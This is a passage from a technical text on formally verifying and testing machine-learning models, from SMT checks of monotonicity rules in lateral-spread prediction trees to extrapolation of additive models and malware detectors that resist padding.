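A standard training constraint directly enforces only the shaking rule, because the other rules are not monotonicity rules. A model that obeys the distance rule automatically obeys the flat-ground rule. Kumar included the flat-ground rule to see whether violations persist where spreading is least plausible.

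Kumar chose the thresholds for Christchurch. Earlier research found that liquefaction has negligible effects at the surface once groundwater is deeper than 3 to 4 m, so the 5 m threshold is cautious. Nobody documented spreading in the city as far as 2.5 km from a free face, or at less than 0.37 g.

Test-set accuracy is a very weak check on the distance rule. Only four training sites fall in the region the rule covers and only one in the flat-ground region, and none of these sites spread. A model could predict spreading throughout the distance rule's region and lose almost no accuracy.

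### Turning trees into a formula

A decision tree is already a set of nested if-then-else expressions. Kumar illustrates the check with two small trees whose outputs add up to the score:

- Tree 1: if w < 2.5, then (if a < 0.42, then 0.3, else 0.5), else (if a < 0.42, then −0.1, else 0.05)
- Tree 2: if d < 1.0, then 0.2, else −0.3

To check the groundwater rule, a solver looks for a violation, which is a site with w > 5 and a score above 0. If w is above 5, it isn't below 2.5, so tree 1 can only return −0.1 or 0.05. Tree 2 can return 0.2 or −0.3. The highest possible sum is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, so the solver returns a counterexample, such as a site with groundwater at 5.5 m, a free face 0.5 km away and shaking of 0.45 g. The model gives this site a 56% chance of spreading.

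If tree 2 returned −0.1 instead of 0.2, the highest sum would be −0.05. The solver would then report that no violation exists, which would prove the rule for every site with groundwater deeper than 5 m.

Kumar's main model has 100 trees and 2,380 leaves. If its splits were all different and evenly divided among the four features, they would cut the domain into about 100 billion boxes, each with a constant score. The solver, of a type called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold together. It doesn't have to check the boxes one by one, because a single condition can rule out many combinations, as w > 5 ruled out half of tree 1. For formulas like these, it always reaches an answer eventually. In the unconstrained trees, the solver found violations of all four rules, each within a second.

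An EBM also translates into if-then-else expressions, because its curves are step functions. The single-feature curves in Kumar's EBM required about 2,900 expressions, and the six pairwise interaction terms required about 23,400. Checking the distance rule for this model took 22 minutes.

Kumar also looked for violations of the distance rule by testing inputs on a grid. With 200 values per feature, the grid had 1.6 billion points, almost 33 million of them in the region the rule covers. After three minutes the grid search had found no violations, whereas the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations lay on slopes below 0.05%, between 2.500 and 2.505 km from a free face, a range narrower than the grid's spacing of about 0.017 km.

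### Proving monotonicity one tree at a time

The shaking rule compares two sites, so a direct check has to include two copies of the model. This took 480 seconds for a boosted-tree model with monotonicity constraints. But a sum of monotone trees is monotone, so Kumar could also check the 100 trees separately, which took 0.6 seconds in total.

A failed check of one tree doesn't prove that the model breaks the rule, because another tree may rise by more at the same point. Checking each tree separately works well for constrained boosted trees, where each tree is monotone. For the unconstrained trees, the solver found an actual violation, where increasing the shaking from 0.42 g to 0.52 g lowered the score by 0.15.

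The same caution applies to EBMs. The unconstrained EBM's shaking curve fell in 272 places, but its interaction terms might have offset these falls. Kumar also varied the shaking directly for 120 sampled site profiles. The score of the unconstrained EBMs fell at some point as shaking increased in 116 of them, so the interaction terms did not remove the violations.

### Train, verify, repair, verify again

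Kumar recommends training for accuracy first, checking the rules, using the counterexamples to choose a repair, and then checking again, because the repair may not be enough. These are the results for five models:

| Model | Groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unconstrained | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | 82.5% |
| Boosted trees, all but slope constrained | Broken | Proved | Broken | Broken | 69.3% |
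| EBM, unconstrained | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | 80.1% |
| EBM, shaking constrained | Broken | Proved | Broken | Broken | 70.5% |
| EBM, all four features constrained | Broken | Proved | Proved | Proved | 67.2% |

Some violations are minor. In the unconstrained models, the counterexamples to the distance rule had predicted probabilities of only 53% or 54%. Others are serious, such as the unconstrained EBM's prediction of an 84% chance of spreading at a site with groundwater at the 5 m limit and a free face 5 m away.

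A monotone constraint on shaking alone fixed only the shaking rule. Constraining all four features also fixed the distance and flat-ground rules, but the solver still found a site with groundwater at 5.003 m and a predicted 50.3% chance of spreading. Monotonicity does not determine how low the score is at 5 m, so the other features can still raise it above 0.

The 50.3% prediction in this last violation is for the one counterexample the solver happened to return, so it may understate the violation, which Kumar describes as a thin margin. That site had a slope of 2.5% and shaking of 0.46 g, while the domain extends to 10.5% and 0.57 g. If the full score is monotone in all four features, the corner argument puts the highest prediction at the steepest, most strongly shaken site, where it could be well above 50.3%. Evaluating the model once at that site would then show whether the margin is thin.

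Limiting the output after training, which Kumar mentions as a possible extension, is a simpler repair for every rule except the shaking rule. The software would replace any positive score with 0 wherever groundwater is deeper than 5 m, or wherever the distance is above 2.5 km and shaking is below 0.35 g. The groundwater, distance and flat-ground rules would then hold by construction for any model. A model that already obeys the shaking rule would still obey it, because the limit applies either at every level of shaking or only at the weakest levels. With this limit, the constrained boosted trees would therefore satisfy all four rules, and their accuracy could change only at sites where the limit applies.

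However, this repair leaves the model unchanged just outside those regions. If a model predicts 84% just past the 5 m limit, it may predict about the same just before it. The limited model would then satisfy the rule but still make an implausible prediction at 4.99 m.

Kumar also compared 33 models with different numbers of trees, tree depths and interaction terms. Accuracy ranged from 74.0% to 84.2% for the unconstrained models and from 67.2% to 70.5% for the constrained models. No model with accuracy above 80% satisfied the shaking rule. The comparison covers only that rule and relies on the 120 sampled profiles, not on proofs.

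### A misleading SHAP explanation

One site that broke the groundwater rule had groundwater at 5.65 m, a free face 1.21 km away, a slope of 4.86% and shaking of 0.51 g. The unconstrained boosted trees gave it a 91% chance of spreading. Kumar used SHAP to divide the score among the features. Distance contributed +1.67, shaking +0.61, slope +0.52 and groundwater only −0.12, although groundwater should have ruled out the prediction. Kumar argues that an engineer would see a nearby free face, strong shaking and a steep slope, and accept the prediction.

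The SHAP values may be right here. The model's fault is that groundwater had little effect on the score. An engineer who knew the groundwater rule could have spotted the violation from the depth and the prediction alone. The hard part is finding such a site. The solver searches for one, but SHAP only explains an input that someone has already chosen.

A plot of SHAP values for all the test sites showed the contribution of shaking decreasing as shaking increased from 0.42 g to 0.52 g. But a plot of sampled points can't rule out other violations.

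### What the lost accuracy may mean

Always predicting no spreading would be right about 58% of the time. The unconstrained boosted trees beat this by about 24 percentage points and the constrained ones by only 11, so the constraints removed more than half of that advantage. This loss is much larger than in most of Koklev's credit models.

One possible explanation for the loss is that the rules are wrong. The distance and flat-ground rules can't account for much of it, because they apply to few sites. Most of it comes from the shaking constraint: the EBM lost 9.6 points with that constraint alone and 12.9 with all four. But the shaking rule has the strongest physical justification of the four.

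A more likely explanation is that the data are missing something. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) trained an EBM on the same earthquake data with elevation as a fifth feature. In their model, groundwater less than 0.7 m deep lowered the predicted risk, although shallow groundwater should raise it because more of the soil is saturated. Only 21 training sites had such shallow groundwater, and only two of those spread. They suspect that soil type, which the model does not include, kept the other sites stable.

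Their Site 2639 shows how a correct prediction can depend on a relationship that makes no physical sense. The site was 90 m from the river and had shaking of 0.52 g, but the ground did not spread. The EBM predicted this correctly because its interaction term for distance and shaking contributed −3.7, as if strong shaking near a river protected the ground. After the researchers corrected the model by hand, the term contributed +3.2 and the prediction was wrong.

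All the sites also come from a single earthquake, so the strength of the shaking depends on where a site is. A model may therefore use shaking as a rough proxy for location and soil type. If so, the constraint removed information that helps in Christchurch in 2011 but would mislead in another earthquake with a different pattern of shaking. Test sites from the same earthquake can't show whether the constraint would also reduce accuracy in other earthquakes. Adding soil data would help, because the loss of accuracy should shrink if missing soil information caused it. Testing the models on another earthquake would be more direct.

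Hsiao and colleagues' hand corrections reduced accuracy less than Kumar's constraints did, but they also guarantee less. The corrections lowered accuracy from 80% to 75%, fixing 56 errors on the test set but introducing 109 new ones, most of them false alarms. The researchers replaced the curves for groundwater, shaking and distance, but changed only the most implausible parts of the interactions among them. They left the interaction between elevation and shaking unchanged, although it had the most influence on the original model's predictions. Nobody has proved that the corrected model's full score rises with shaking.

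### Looking for other faults in tree models

Sometimes no monotonicity rule is appropriate, but a sudden reversal would still be suspicious. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, describe a university that rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. They call this a glitch, and a monotone model can't have one. In a boosted-tree model for breast cancer, their solver found a tiny range of one cell-shape measurement in which the predicted chance of cancer dropped sharply and then rose again. Three oncologists confirmed this was an anomaly. In most cases the solver could handle up to 1,000 trees within about an hour and a half.

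A lender might also ask whether changing one particular feature can ever reverse a decision. In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) answer such questions for models with up to 800 trees. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard even if every tree has only one split, which makes the model additive.

This is harder than finding an additive model's highest score, because a small change reverses a decision only if the other features bring the score close to the threshold. Suppose four other features can add 3, 7, 12 and 20 points respectively, and the decision can change only if they add exactly 22. The check then requires finding a combination that adds up to 22, here 3 + 7 + 12, and each additional feature doubles the number of possible combinations. The problem remains manageable when there are only a few other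 features.

Varshney and colleagues found that counterexamples often look nothing like real data, so they steer their search toward realistic inputs and can exclude regions that contain no data. This approach helps a developer find faults likely to affect real customers. It is less suitable for proving a rule like Kumar's distance rule, which exists because the region it covers has so little data.

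A single counterexample doesn't show how common violations are. In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) calculate upper and lower limits on the share of the input space in which a model breaks a fairness rule. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the regions in which a change to chosen features can reverse the output. Neither result shows how many people are affected. A violation that covers 1% of the input space might affect no applicants or a fifth of them.

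Kumar's quick results also depend on there being only four features and a moderate number of trees. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verification time grew exponentially with model size. For neural networks, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking monotonicity is as hard as certifying that small input changes can't alter a decision, so the same solvers can do both.

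A model designed for verification must still be checked with a solver. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) presents a model of aircraft engine wear with 333 rules and 13 inputs. Its structure would allow a solver to prove properties such as monotonicity, but the researchers did not run one and state that none of these properties counts as proved.

### Rounding errors and the deployed model

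Solvers like Kumar's use exact arithmetic, but the software that makes the predictions rounds its numbers, so a proof about the exact model may not hold for the deployed one. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives a simple example. In standard double precision, with rounding down, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts first.

Kumar converted the thresholds and inputs to the 32-bit numbers that XGBoost uses and ran every counterexample through the real model. These runs confirm the violations, but no single run can confirm a proof that the model meets a requirement. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, note that the verifier and the deployed software must use the same precision and the same formula. Adding up the trees' outputs and then dividing by the number of trees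 can give a slightly different result from dividing each output first.

How much rounding matters depends on the rule. Even if a proof shows that the exact score never exceeds 0, rounding could push the computed score above 0 when the highest exact score is just below it. The developer can prevent this by proving a slightly stricter limit. With 100 trees and a running total that stays between −16 and 16, rounding in the 32-bit additions changes the score by less than 0.0001, so a limit of −0.0001 is enough. Monotonicity is safer, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If every tree is monotone and the software always adds their outputs in the same order, the rounded sum is monotone too.

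Rounding also causes verifiers to give conflicting results. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only when a small tolerance was allowed. One program could prove a property while another found a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Under the new rules, a counterexample must violate the original property without any tolerance to overturn another program's proof. Results very close to the limit can still depend on the software that runs the network.

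### Inputs outside the proof

Kumar's domain contains 7,289 of the 7,291 sites, but a future earthquake could easily produce shaking above the domain's upper limit of 0.57 g. Extending the proof would take little work, since a tree model's score stays constant beyond its last split. The prediction would then be the same at 0.9 g as at 0.57 g, with no data to support this.

Another option is to reject such inputs. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network from Airbus Helicopters that uses 14 flight parameters to estimate a helicopter's weight during takeoff, because no onboard sensor measures it. The software marks an estimate as invalid if the inputs fall outside the permitted domain, and limits every estimate to the range between the empty weight and the maximum takeoff weight. The onboard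 version must also reproduce the trained model's output bit for bit, which avoids the rounding problem.

These measures guarantee that the weight is possible but not that it is correct, so the engineers rely on statistics for accuracy. The average error on test data must be below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight, and the test set must be large enough to give at least a 99% probability that the average error across the whole domain is within 5% of the measured figure.

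## Judging whether predictions on unseen inputs will be accurate

The helicopter engineers could estimate their model's accuracy from statistics because their test data represented the flights they cared about. A lender can't do this for kinds of applicant it has never seen, because it has no recorded outcomes for them. It can still have good reason to trust a prediction about them if the real process has the same form as the model and the data determine every part of the model that the prediction uses.

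Suppose a lender wants to predict its average loss on defaulted loans, in thousands of dollars, from whether the borrower has many late payments and whether the borrower has a new job. It has never lent to anyone with both.

| | Long-held job | New job |
|---|---|---|
| Few late payments | 1 | 2 |
| Many late payments | 3 | ? |

In an additive model, many late payments add 2 and a new job adds 1, so the missing average is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Every additive model that fits the three known cells predicts 4.

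If late payments are a worse sign for borrowers in new jobs, the true average for borrowers with both could be 6 while the averages in the other three cells stay the same. Unless the lender assumes more about how losses arise, data from those three cells cannot reveal this interaction, and the additive model will pass every test on held-back records from them.

The answer also depends on the scale on which effects add. If the three known cells had default rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, a model that adds probabilities and one that adds log-odds would both fit those rates perfectly, but the first would predict 40% for the fourth cell and the second 49%.

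### How far a few known combinations reach

If the true process is additive, data on a small share of the possible feature combinations can be enough to predict the rest. *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) gives the condition for two features that each take a limited number of values. In a table with one feature's values as rows and the other's as columns, a row and a column are linked if the data contain that combination. If the links join all the rows and columns into one network, the known cells determine an additive model everywhere in the table.

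If the averages in a two-by-two table are additive, any three of them determine the fourth, but two diagonal ones don't determine the other two. If a lender knew only that the top-left average is 1 and the bottom-right average is 4, additivity would require the other two to add up to 5, but they could be 3 and 2 or 10 and −5.

If an additive model has two features with ten values each, its outputs on 19 of the 100 combinations can be enough to determine the rest. With ten such features there are ten billion possible inputs, and 91 well-chosen ones are enough. These are one baseline input and, for each feature, the nine inputs that differ from the baseline only in that feature.

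Real averages contain noise, so the accuracy of a prediction also depends on which combinations the lender knows. If it knows the whole first row and first column, it can calculate any missing cell from three known ones. When each known average has an independent standard error of 1, the estimate for the missing cell has a standard error of √3, or about 1.7. If the 19 known cells instead form a staircase along the diagonal, the estimate for the cell in the far corner depends on all 19 of them, and its standard error is √19, or about 4.4.

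Dong and Ma's theorem for such tables reflects this difference. It limits how much larger the average squared gap between two additive models' predictions can be on new data than on the training data. Suppose the training records are spread evenly over the 19 known cells, and future borrowers are spread evenly over the rows and over the columns. The average squared gap can then grow by a factor of at most 38 if the known cells are the first row and column, and at most about 280 if they form the staircase.

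### The theorem for continuous features

Dong and Ma give the example of predicting lightning storms on the US east coast with a model trained on west coast cities. Temperature and rainfall have similar ranges on both coasts, but on the west coast the rainy season coincides with the winter cold. Many east coast days therefore combine familiar temperatures and rainfall in ways that are absent from the training data.

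Their theorem for continuous features makes four assumptions:

- The true function is additive.
- Each feature has the same distribution in the new setting as in training, although the features may combine differently.
- Every pair of features follows a two-dimensional normal distribution.
- The features' covariance matrix is well conditioned, which means that no feature is nearly a weighted sum of the others. Formally, after rescaling each feature to a variance of 1, the smallest eigenvalue λ of the matrix must not be close to zero.

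With d features, the mean squared error in the new setting is then at most d/λ times the error in training. Error here means the distance from the true function, leaving out random noise in the outcomes. For two features with correlation ρ, λ is 1 − |ρ|, which gives these limits:

| Correlation in training | Largest possible increase in squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 20 times |
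| 0.99 | 200 times |
| 1 | No limit |

The proof for two features is short. Subtract the true function from the model. Both are additive, so the difference is additive too, and we can write it as g1(x1) + g2(x2), where each part averages zero. (A constant error carries over to the new setting unchanged.)

This difference can be small in training because both parts are small or because they cancel. To cancel, g1(x1) must rise whenever g2(x2) falls. But if two normally distributed features have correlation ρ, a function of one and a function of the other can't be correlated more strongly than |ρ|. The average of (g1 + g2)² in training is therefore at least (1 − |ρ|) times the sum of the averages of g1² and g2².

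In the new setting, the parts may no longer cancel. Each feature still has its old distribution, so the averages of g1² and g2² stay the same, and the average of (g1 + g2)² is at most twice their sum. Dividing this by the lower limit in the original setting, which is (1 − |ρ|) times the same sum, gives 2/(1 − |ρ|).

The paper also covers functions that are only approximately additive. At a correlation of 0.9, the error in the new setting is at most 80 times the training error plus 164 times the error of the best additive approximation. This bound is far too loose to guarantee any particular accuracy for a lender. Its second term also includes the approximation's error in the new setting, where the lender has no outcomes. The theorem is more useful for showing what must be true before a low training error is evidence of accuracy on new combinations.

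In a simulation with an additive true function, Dong and Ma compared an additive pair of neural networks with a single unrestricted network. The two models' training errors were almost equal, at 0.00100 and 0.00105. On new combinations of inputs, the additive model's error rose only to 0.00118, while the unrestricted network's rose to 0.01235. The unrestricted network could also have represented the additive function, but fitting the training data didn't require it to. Dong and Ma also prove that a two-layer ReLU network can match the true function perfectly on the training data and be wrong by any amount elsewhere.

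### New combinations in images

The same principle works when the features have to be learned. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, trained networks on images of two balls at different heights. The training images never showed both balls in the upper half. Each network had to compress an image into two numbers and then reconstruct it with a decoder.

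An additive decoder drew a separate image from each of two learned numbers and added the images together. It and an unrestricted decoder both reconstructed the training images well, but only the additive one could produce pictures with both balls high. On such images, the correlation between the learned numbers and the true heights was 89.5% for the additive decoder and 73.7% for the unrestricted one.

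Lachapelle and colleagues prove that this works under several conditions. The reconstruction must be exact, the known combinations must form one connected region, and each object's image must change in a sufficiently nonlinear way as the object moves. If the images were linear functions of the heights, the network could mix the two heights and still reconstruct the images exactly.

The additive form fails when one ball hides part of the other, because the picture is then no longer the sum of two separate pictures. The researchers therefore left such images out of the dataset in which the balls could move in both directions.

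Predicting the effect of a new combination requires a rule for combining its parts, even when each part has been identified correctly. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) shows this for interventions. Data can identify the shift that each observed intervention causes even if the shifts do not add up, but predicting the effect of an untested combination requires them to add up.

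### When two features always move together

Suppose a lender gets late-payment counts x1 and x2 from two credit bureaus, and the two counts were equal for every past applicant. The scores 2x1 and 2x2 then fit the past data equally well, and both are additive and monotone. If a new applicant has one late payment at the first bureau and none at the second, the first model gives a score of 2 and the second gives 0.

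More applicants with equal counts would not help choose between the models. Monotonicity does narrow the answer, because the score at (1, 0) must lie between the scores at (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are 0 and 2. Without it, 100x1 − 98x2 would also fit, and it gives a score of 100 at (1, 0).

This is an extreme case of concurvity, in which the curves of other features can nearly reproduce one feature's curve on the training data. Adding any multiple of that curve to the model and subtracting the same multiple of its reproduction then barely changes the training error. This case corresponds to the bottom rows of the correlation table, where the limit on the new error becomes very large or disappears.

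Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, distinguish concurvity from a harmless ambiguity. Adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another changes how the curves look but not the prediction for any input. Under concurvity, different sets of curves that fit the data equally well can give different predictions once the features stop moving together.

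They demonstrate the problem with simulated data. The outcome depends directly on three features, X1, X5 and X6, and one part of it is X5³. But X5 is itself almost exactly X3², so X3 to the sixth power is a good substitute. They trained neural additive models on different sets of features and measured the root mean squared error on test data, with the variation over five random seeds:

| Features available | Test error |
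|---|---|
| All features | 0.5205 ± 0.0096 |
| X1, X5 and X6 | 0.5281 ± 0.0123 |
| X1, X3 and X6 | 0.5387 ± 0.0092 |

The outcome contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so no model could do much better than this. The two smaller models differ by only 2%. But at an input with X3 = 1 and X5 = 0, the true contribution is 0, while a model that has learned the substitute gives about 1, an error twice the standard deviation of the noise. The test data contain no such input because X5 stays close to X3².

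Some developers add a training penalty for correlation between the outputs of different curves. Zhang and colleagues point out that when two features are identical, the penalized model arbitrarily uses one and ignores the other. The curves become more stable and easier to read, but the applicant with counts of 1 and 0 still gets a score of 2 or 0, depending on which feature the model uses. In another simulation, the penalty reduced the linear correlation between two curves, but they remained nonlinearly dependent.

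Zhang and colleagues suggest that one stable model may be enough for automating decisions, where the main requirement is predictable behaviour. This seems too generous if the decisions include people whose features don't follow the usual correlations, since their scores would be predictable but could be wrong. Their recommendation to give experts several models that fit about equally well is more useful here. If the models disagree widely about a new applicant, the data do not determine the prediction. Agreement is weaker evidence that the prediction is accurate, because every additive model predicts a loss of 4 in the first table even if the true loss is 6.

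### Values beyond the highest on record

When a feature's value lies outside its known range, the model's continuation of the curve decides the prediction, and developers often never choose it.

The late-payments curve from the spline example has values of 0, 0.8, 1.5 and 2.0 at 0, 1, 3 and 6 late payments. The table shows three ways to extend it to 12 late payments and the probability each gives for an applicant whose other two features contribute nothing.

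| Continuation | Contribution at 12 | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| Stay level | 2.0 | 50% |
| Continue the last straight line | 3.0 | 73.1% |
| Use the cubic curve through the four points | 12.2 | 99.996% |

All three curves pass through the same four points and never fall, so a monotonicity rule permits all of them.

EBMs and boosted trees fit step functions, which stay level beyond the range of the training data. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, note that this can be desirable because the predictions stay within the range of observed outcomes. How a spline extrapolates depends on its boundary rule. A natural cubic spline continues as a straight line, while other settings hold the curve level or extend its last cubic piece.

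Along any straight path away from the origin, a ReLU network eventually becomes linear because it has a finite number of bends. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves that this happens quickly for two-layer networks trained by gradient descent. The network's slope approaches a constant, and the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. The proof assumes that the network is so wide that training behaves like a simpler, well-understood method.

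Shen and Meinshausen describe the behaviour of neural networks outside the data as arbitrary. This is compatible with predictions following a straight line there, because networks that fit the data equally well can produce lines with different slopes.

Xu and colleagues conclude that these networks can't extrapolate most nonlinear functions, but can learn a linear one if the training data cover every direction. A developer can therefore transform the inputs so that the network only has to learn a linear function. If risk is linear in the logarithm of income, a network that receives log income is much more likely to be right about very high incomes. But the developer needs outside knowledge to choose the logarithm, because several transformations may fit the known incomes.

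*Progression* (2024) compared several methods on simulated additive data with test inputs far outside the training range. Random forests that extrapolate in a straight line did much better than ordinary ones, whose predictions stay constant there. This result depended on the simulated curves continuing to change beyond the training data. If the real curve levels off, the ordinary forest will be more accurate.

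Adding another shape constraint can narrow the range of possible predictions. If the late-payments curve must rise with diminishing returns, its slope above six can't exceed its average slope between three and six. Its value at 12 must then lie between 2.0 and 3.0, which excludes the cubic curve and puts the probability between 50% and 73.1%. That range is reliable only if the returns really diminish.

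Suau, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Shape-Preserving Networks*, build neural networks that obey rules such as monotonicity and diminishing returns by construction. A small network produces a number at each point, and the softplus function makes it positive. The curve is the running total of these positive numbers, so it can only rise. For diminishing returns, an inner running total makes the slope decrease, and an outer softplus keeps it positive. The networks can also include pairwise terms, with a correction wherever these would break a rule that the separate curves obey.

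The software calculates the totals on a grid and joins the points with straight lines, which preserves monotonicity and diminishing returns. These constraints hold only within a domain the developer sets in advance, though it can extend beyond the data.

Suau and colleagues tested the networks on an industrial chiller's power use and on controlling a pendulum. They report that predictions outside the training data stayed physically plausible where those of standard networks diverged. Developers can also build known facts into the model in addition to the data. For example, gravity exerts no turning force on a vertical pendulum, so they can make the curve pass exactly through zero there. If a rising curve must reach a known value at the upper end of the domain, it can't exceed that value anywhere in the domain.

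### What the spread of outcomes can reveal

The spread of outcomes can contain information that their average does not. Shen and Meinshausen compare two processes:

- outcome = g(x) + noise
- outcome = g(x + noise)

Suppose x is an applicant's recorded debt-to-income ratio, the highest recorded ratio is 60%, and the outcome is the size of the loss. In the first process, losses at 60% contain information only about g at 60%. In the second, some people recorded at 60% have losses that reflect a ratio of 70%, for example because the records miss some of their debts.

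If g always rises, then among people with the same recorded ratio, those with higher noise have larger losses. Suppose the noise has a median of zero and a 90th percentile of 10 percentage points. The 90th percentile of losses among people recorded at 50% then equals the median loss at 60%, so the lender can work out the size of the noise by comparing losses at ratios within the known range. Even with no records at 70%, it can then find the median loss there from the 90th percentile of losses at 60%.

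Engression, Shen and Meinshausen's method, trains a network to reproduce the whole distribution of outcomes for each input. They prove that it can recover a strictly monotone function g beyond the data if the noise is added to the input before g is applied. Fitting only the average or a single percentile is not enough, even under the same assumptions. More noise allows g to be recovered further out, because the noisy inputs extend further past the edge of the data. When the noise enters elsewhere, engression extrapolates in a straight line in the quadratic models they analysed.

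They consider noise of this kind typical of many real datasets. But a spread that changes with x can have other causes. Applicants with high debts might be a more varied group, and the method would then wrongly treat that variety as information about higher debts. Also, only a few records are far enough from the median to provide any information about distant values.

The spread of losses within each known cell can also help predict the missing cell in the loss table, because the three known averages fit both an additive and a multiplicative process. If the effects add up and the noise is added at the end, losses vary by the same amount in every cell. If the effects and the noise multiply, losses are three times as spread out in the cell with an average of 3 as in the cell with an average of 1, and the predicted average for the missing cell is 3 × 2 = 6.

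*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, August 2026) turns this idea into a method called DExtrI. It learns interactions from data in which only one feature at a time is nonzero, such as tests of single drugs. The model has one curve per feature, plus interaction terms in which noise enters before a nonlinear function is applied.

They prove that such data can determine the interactions under strict conditions. The interaction part must always rise with the noise, the noise must be unbounded, and the nonlinear functions can't be polynomials. The last condition excludes even the product x1·x2, because it equals ½(x1 + x2)² minus a separate curve for each feature, and the square is a polynomial. Their neural network software doesn't enforce all of these conditions.

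The method was tested on two collections of cancer drug experiments by training it on single drugs and predicting the effects of combinations. The table shows the mean squared error relative to the variance of the single-drug results.

| Method | O'Neil data | ALMANAC data |
|---|---|---|
| DExtrI | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Neural additive model | 1.68 | 0.73 |
| Engression | 1.48 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary neural network | 2.52 | 0.81 |

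DExtrI was clearly the best on the O'Neil data, but its error was about as large as the variance of the single-drug results. On ALMANAC, the additive model did best, even though DExtrI had over a million single-drug measurements to learn from.

Šola and colleagues also predicted the error rates of small neural networks from their training settings, using 39 runs per task that each changed at most one setting. DExtrI had the lowest error on seven of eight tasks, though on one of the seven the margin was negligible. On the eighth it did worse than every other method, including a linear model. They note that data varying only one feature at a time give little help in choosing the number of interaction terms, and that testing on other data is a better guide. This also applies to choosing between DExtrI and an additive model.

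### Testing on combinations held back from training

A developer can simulate unseen inputs by removing whole groups of input combinations from the training data and testing on them. Gupta and colleagues applied the same principle when they tested on unfamiliar app categories.

Šola and colleagues did this with several public datasets. They trained on records in which at most one feature was far from its usual value and tested on the rest. These are the mean squared errors of the additive and ordinary neural networks, relative to the variance of the training outcomes:

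| Dataset | Share used for training | Additive | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals in Seoul | 10% | 1.19 | 1.76 |
| Bike rentals in Seoul | 25% | 0.52 | 1.13 |
| Power plant output | 10% | 70.2 | 21.3 |
| Power plant output | 25% | 4.37 | 4.93 |
| Noise from an aerofoil | 10% | 15.0 | 4.54 |
| Noise from an aerofoil | 24% | 11.4 | 2.51 |

The additive form helped with bike rentals but made the errors several times larger for aerofoil noise. Results for the power plant varied widely between random seeds. Nearly all the errors are above 1, so they exceed the variance of the training outcomes. Interactions, correlated features or poorly covered parts of the curves could explain the additive model's failures. Dong and Ma's much better result came from a simulation in which the true function was additive and each feature kept its distribution.

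A lender could train its model without any borrowers who have both more than two late payments and less than two years in their job, then test it on them. Accurate predictions would support additivity for more extreme combinations of the same two features, though the features might interact only at the extremes. Inaccurate predictions would be a reason to add an interaction term, but this would make worst cases harder to compute, and fitting the term would require records of borrowers with that combination.

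A few records of the missing combination can be more useful than any number of records of other combinations. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 2, the average loss on 16 defaulted loans from the fourth cell of the loss table would have a standard error of 0.5. That is precise enough to distinguish an average of 4 from an average of 6. The lender might be able to get such records from another lender.

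## Guarantees when an opponent chooses the inputs

Unlike most loan applicants, attackers who write malicious files often search for weak spots in the model, and they can keep changing a file until the detector accepts it. Good results on a test set are weak evidence about such files, because the attacker is looking for inputs the developer never tested.

Adding harmless content is one of the simplest changes an opponent can make. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026), one detector caught 88% of 111 malicious files, but only 50% when harmless padding made up a quarter of the description it received.

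### Two conditions for resisting added content

A detector usually has two parts. A feature extractor turns the file into numbers, such as how often it calls a certain system function, and a classifier turns these numbers into a score. The detector raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, show that added content can never cancel an alarm if two conditions hold:

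- Adding content never lowers any feature.
- The classifier's score never falls when a feature rises.

Together, these conditions mean that added content cannot lower the score, however much the attacker adds and however well they know the model.

Neither condition is enough alone. Suppose a file contains 10 suspicious strings (short pieces of text, such as function names) and 40 ordinary ones, and its author adds another 150 ordinary ones. The table shows three possible scores.

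| Score | Can added content lower a feature? | Is the score monotone in its features? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suspicious strings | No | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Share of strings that are suspicious | Yes | Yes | 20% | 5% |
| Suspicious strings − 0.05 × ordinary strings | No | No | 8 | 0.5 |

The second score fails because its feature is a proportion, and the third because it counts ordinary strings as evidence of innocence.

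Real detectors often use proportions. EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features for Windows programs, includes histograms of the characters in a file's readable text. Gimenez and colleagues ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files that each model had detected. Boosted trees with monotonicity constraints on the EMBER features still detected 73.5% of the files, compared with 75.0% for unconstrained trees. The constraints gave no protection because the features violated the first condition.

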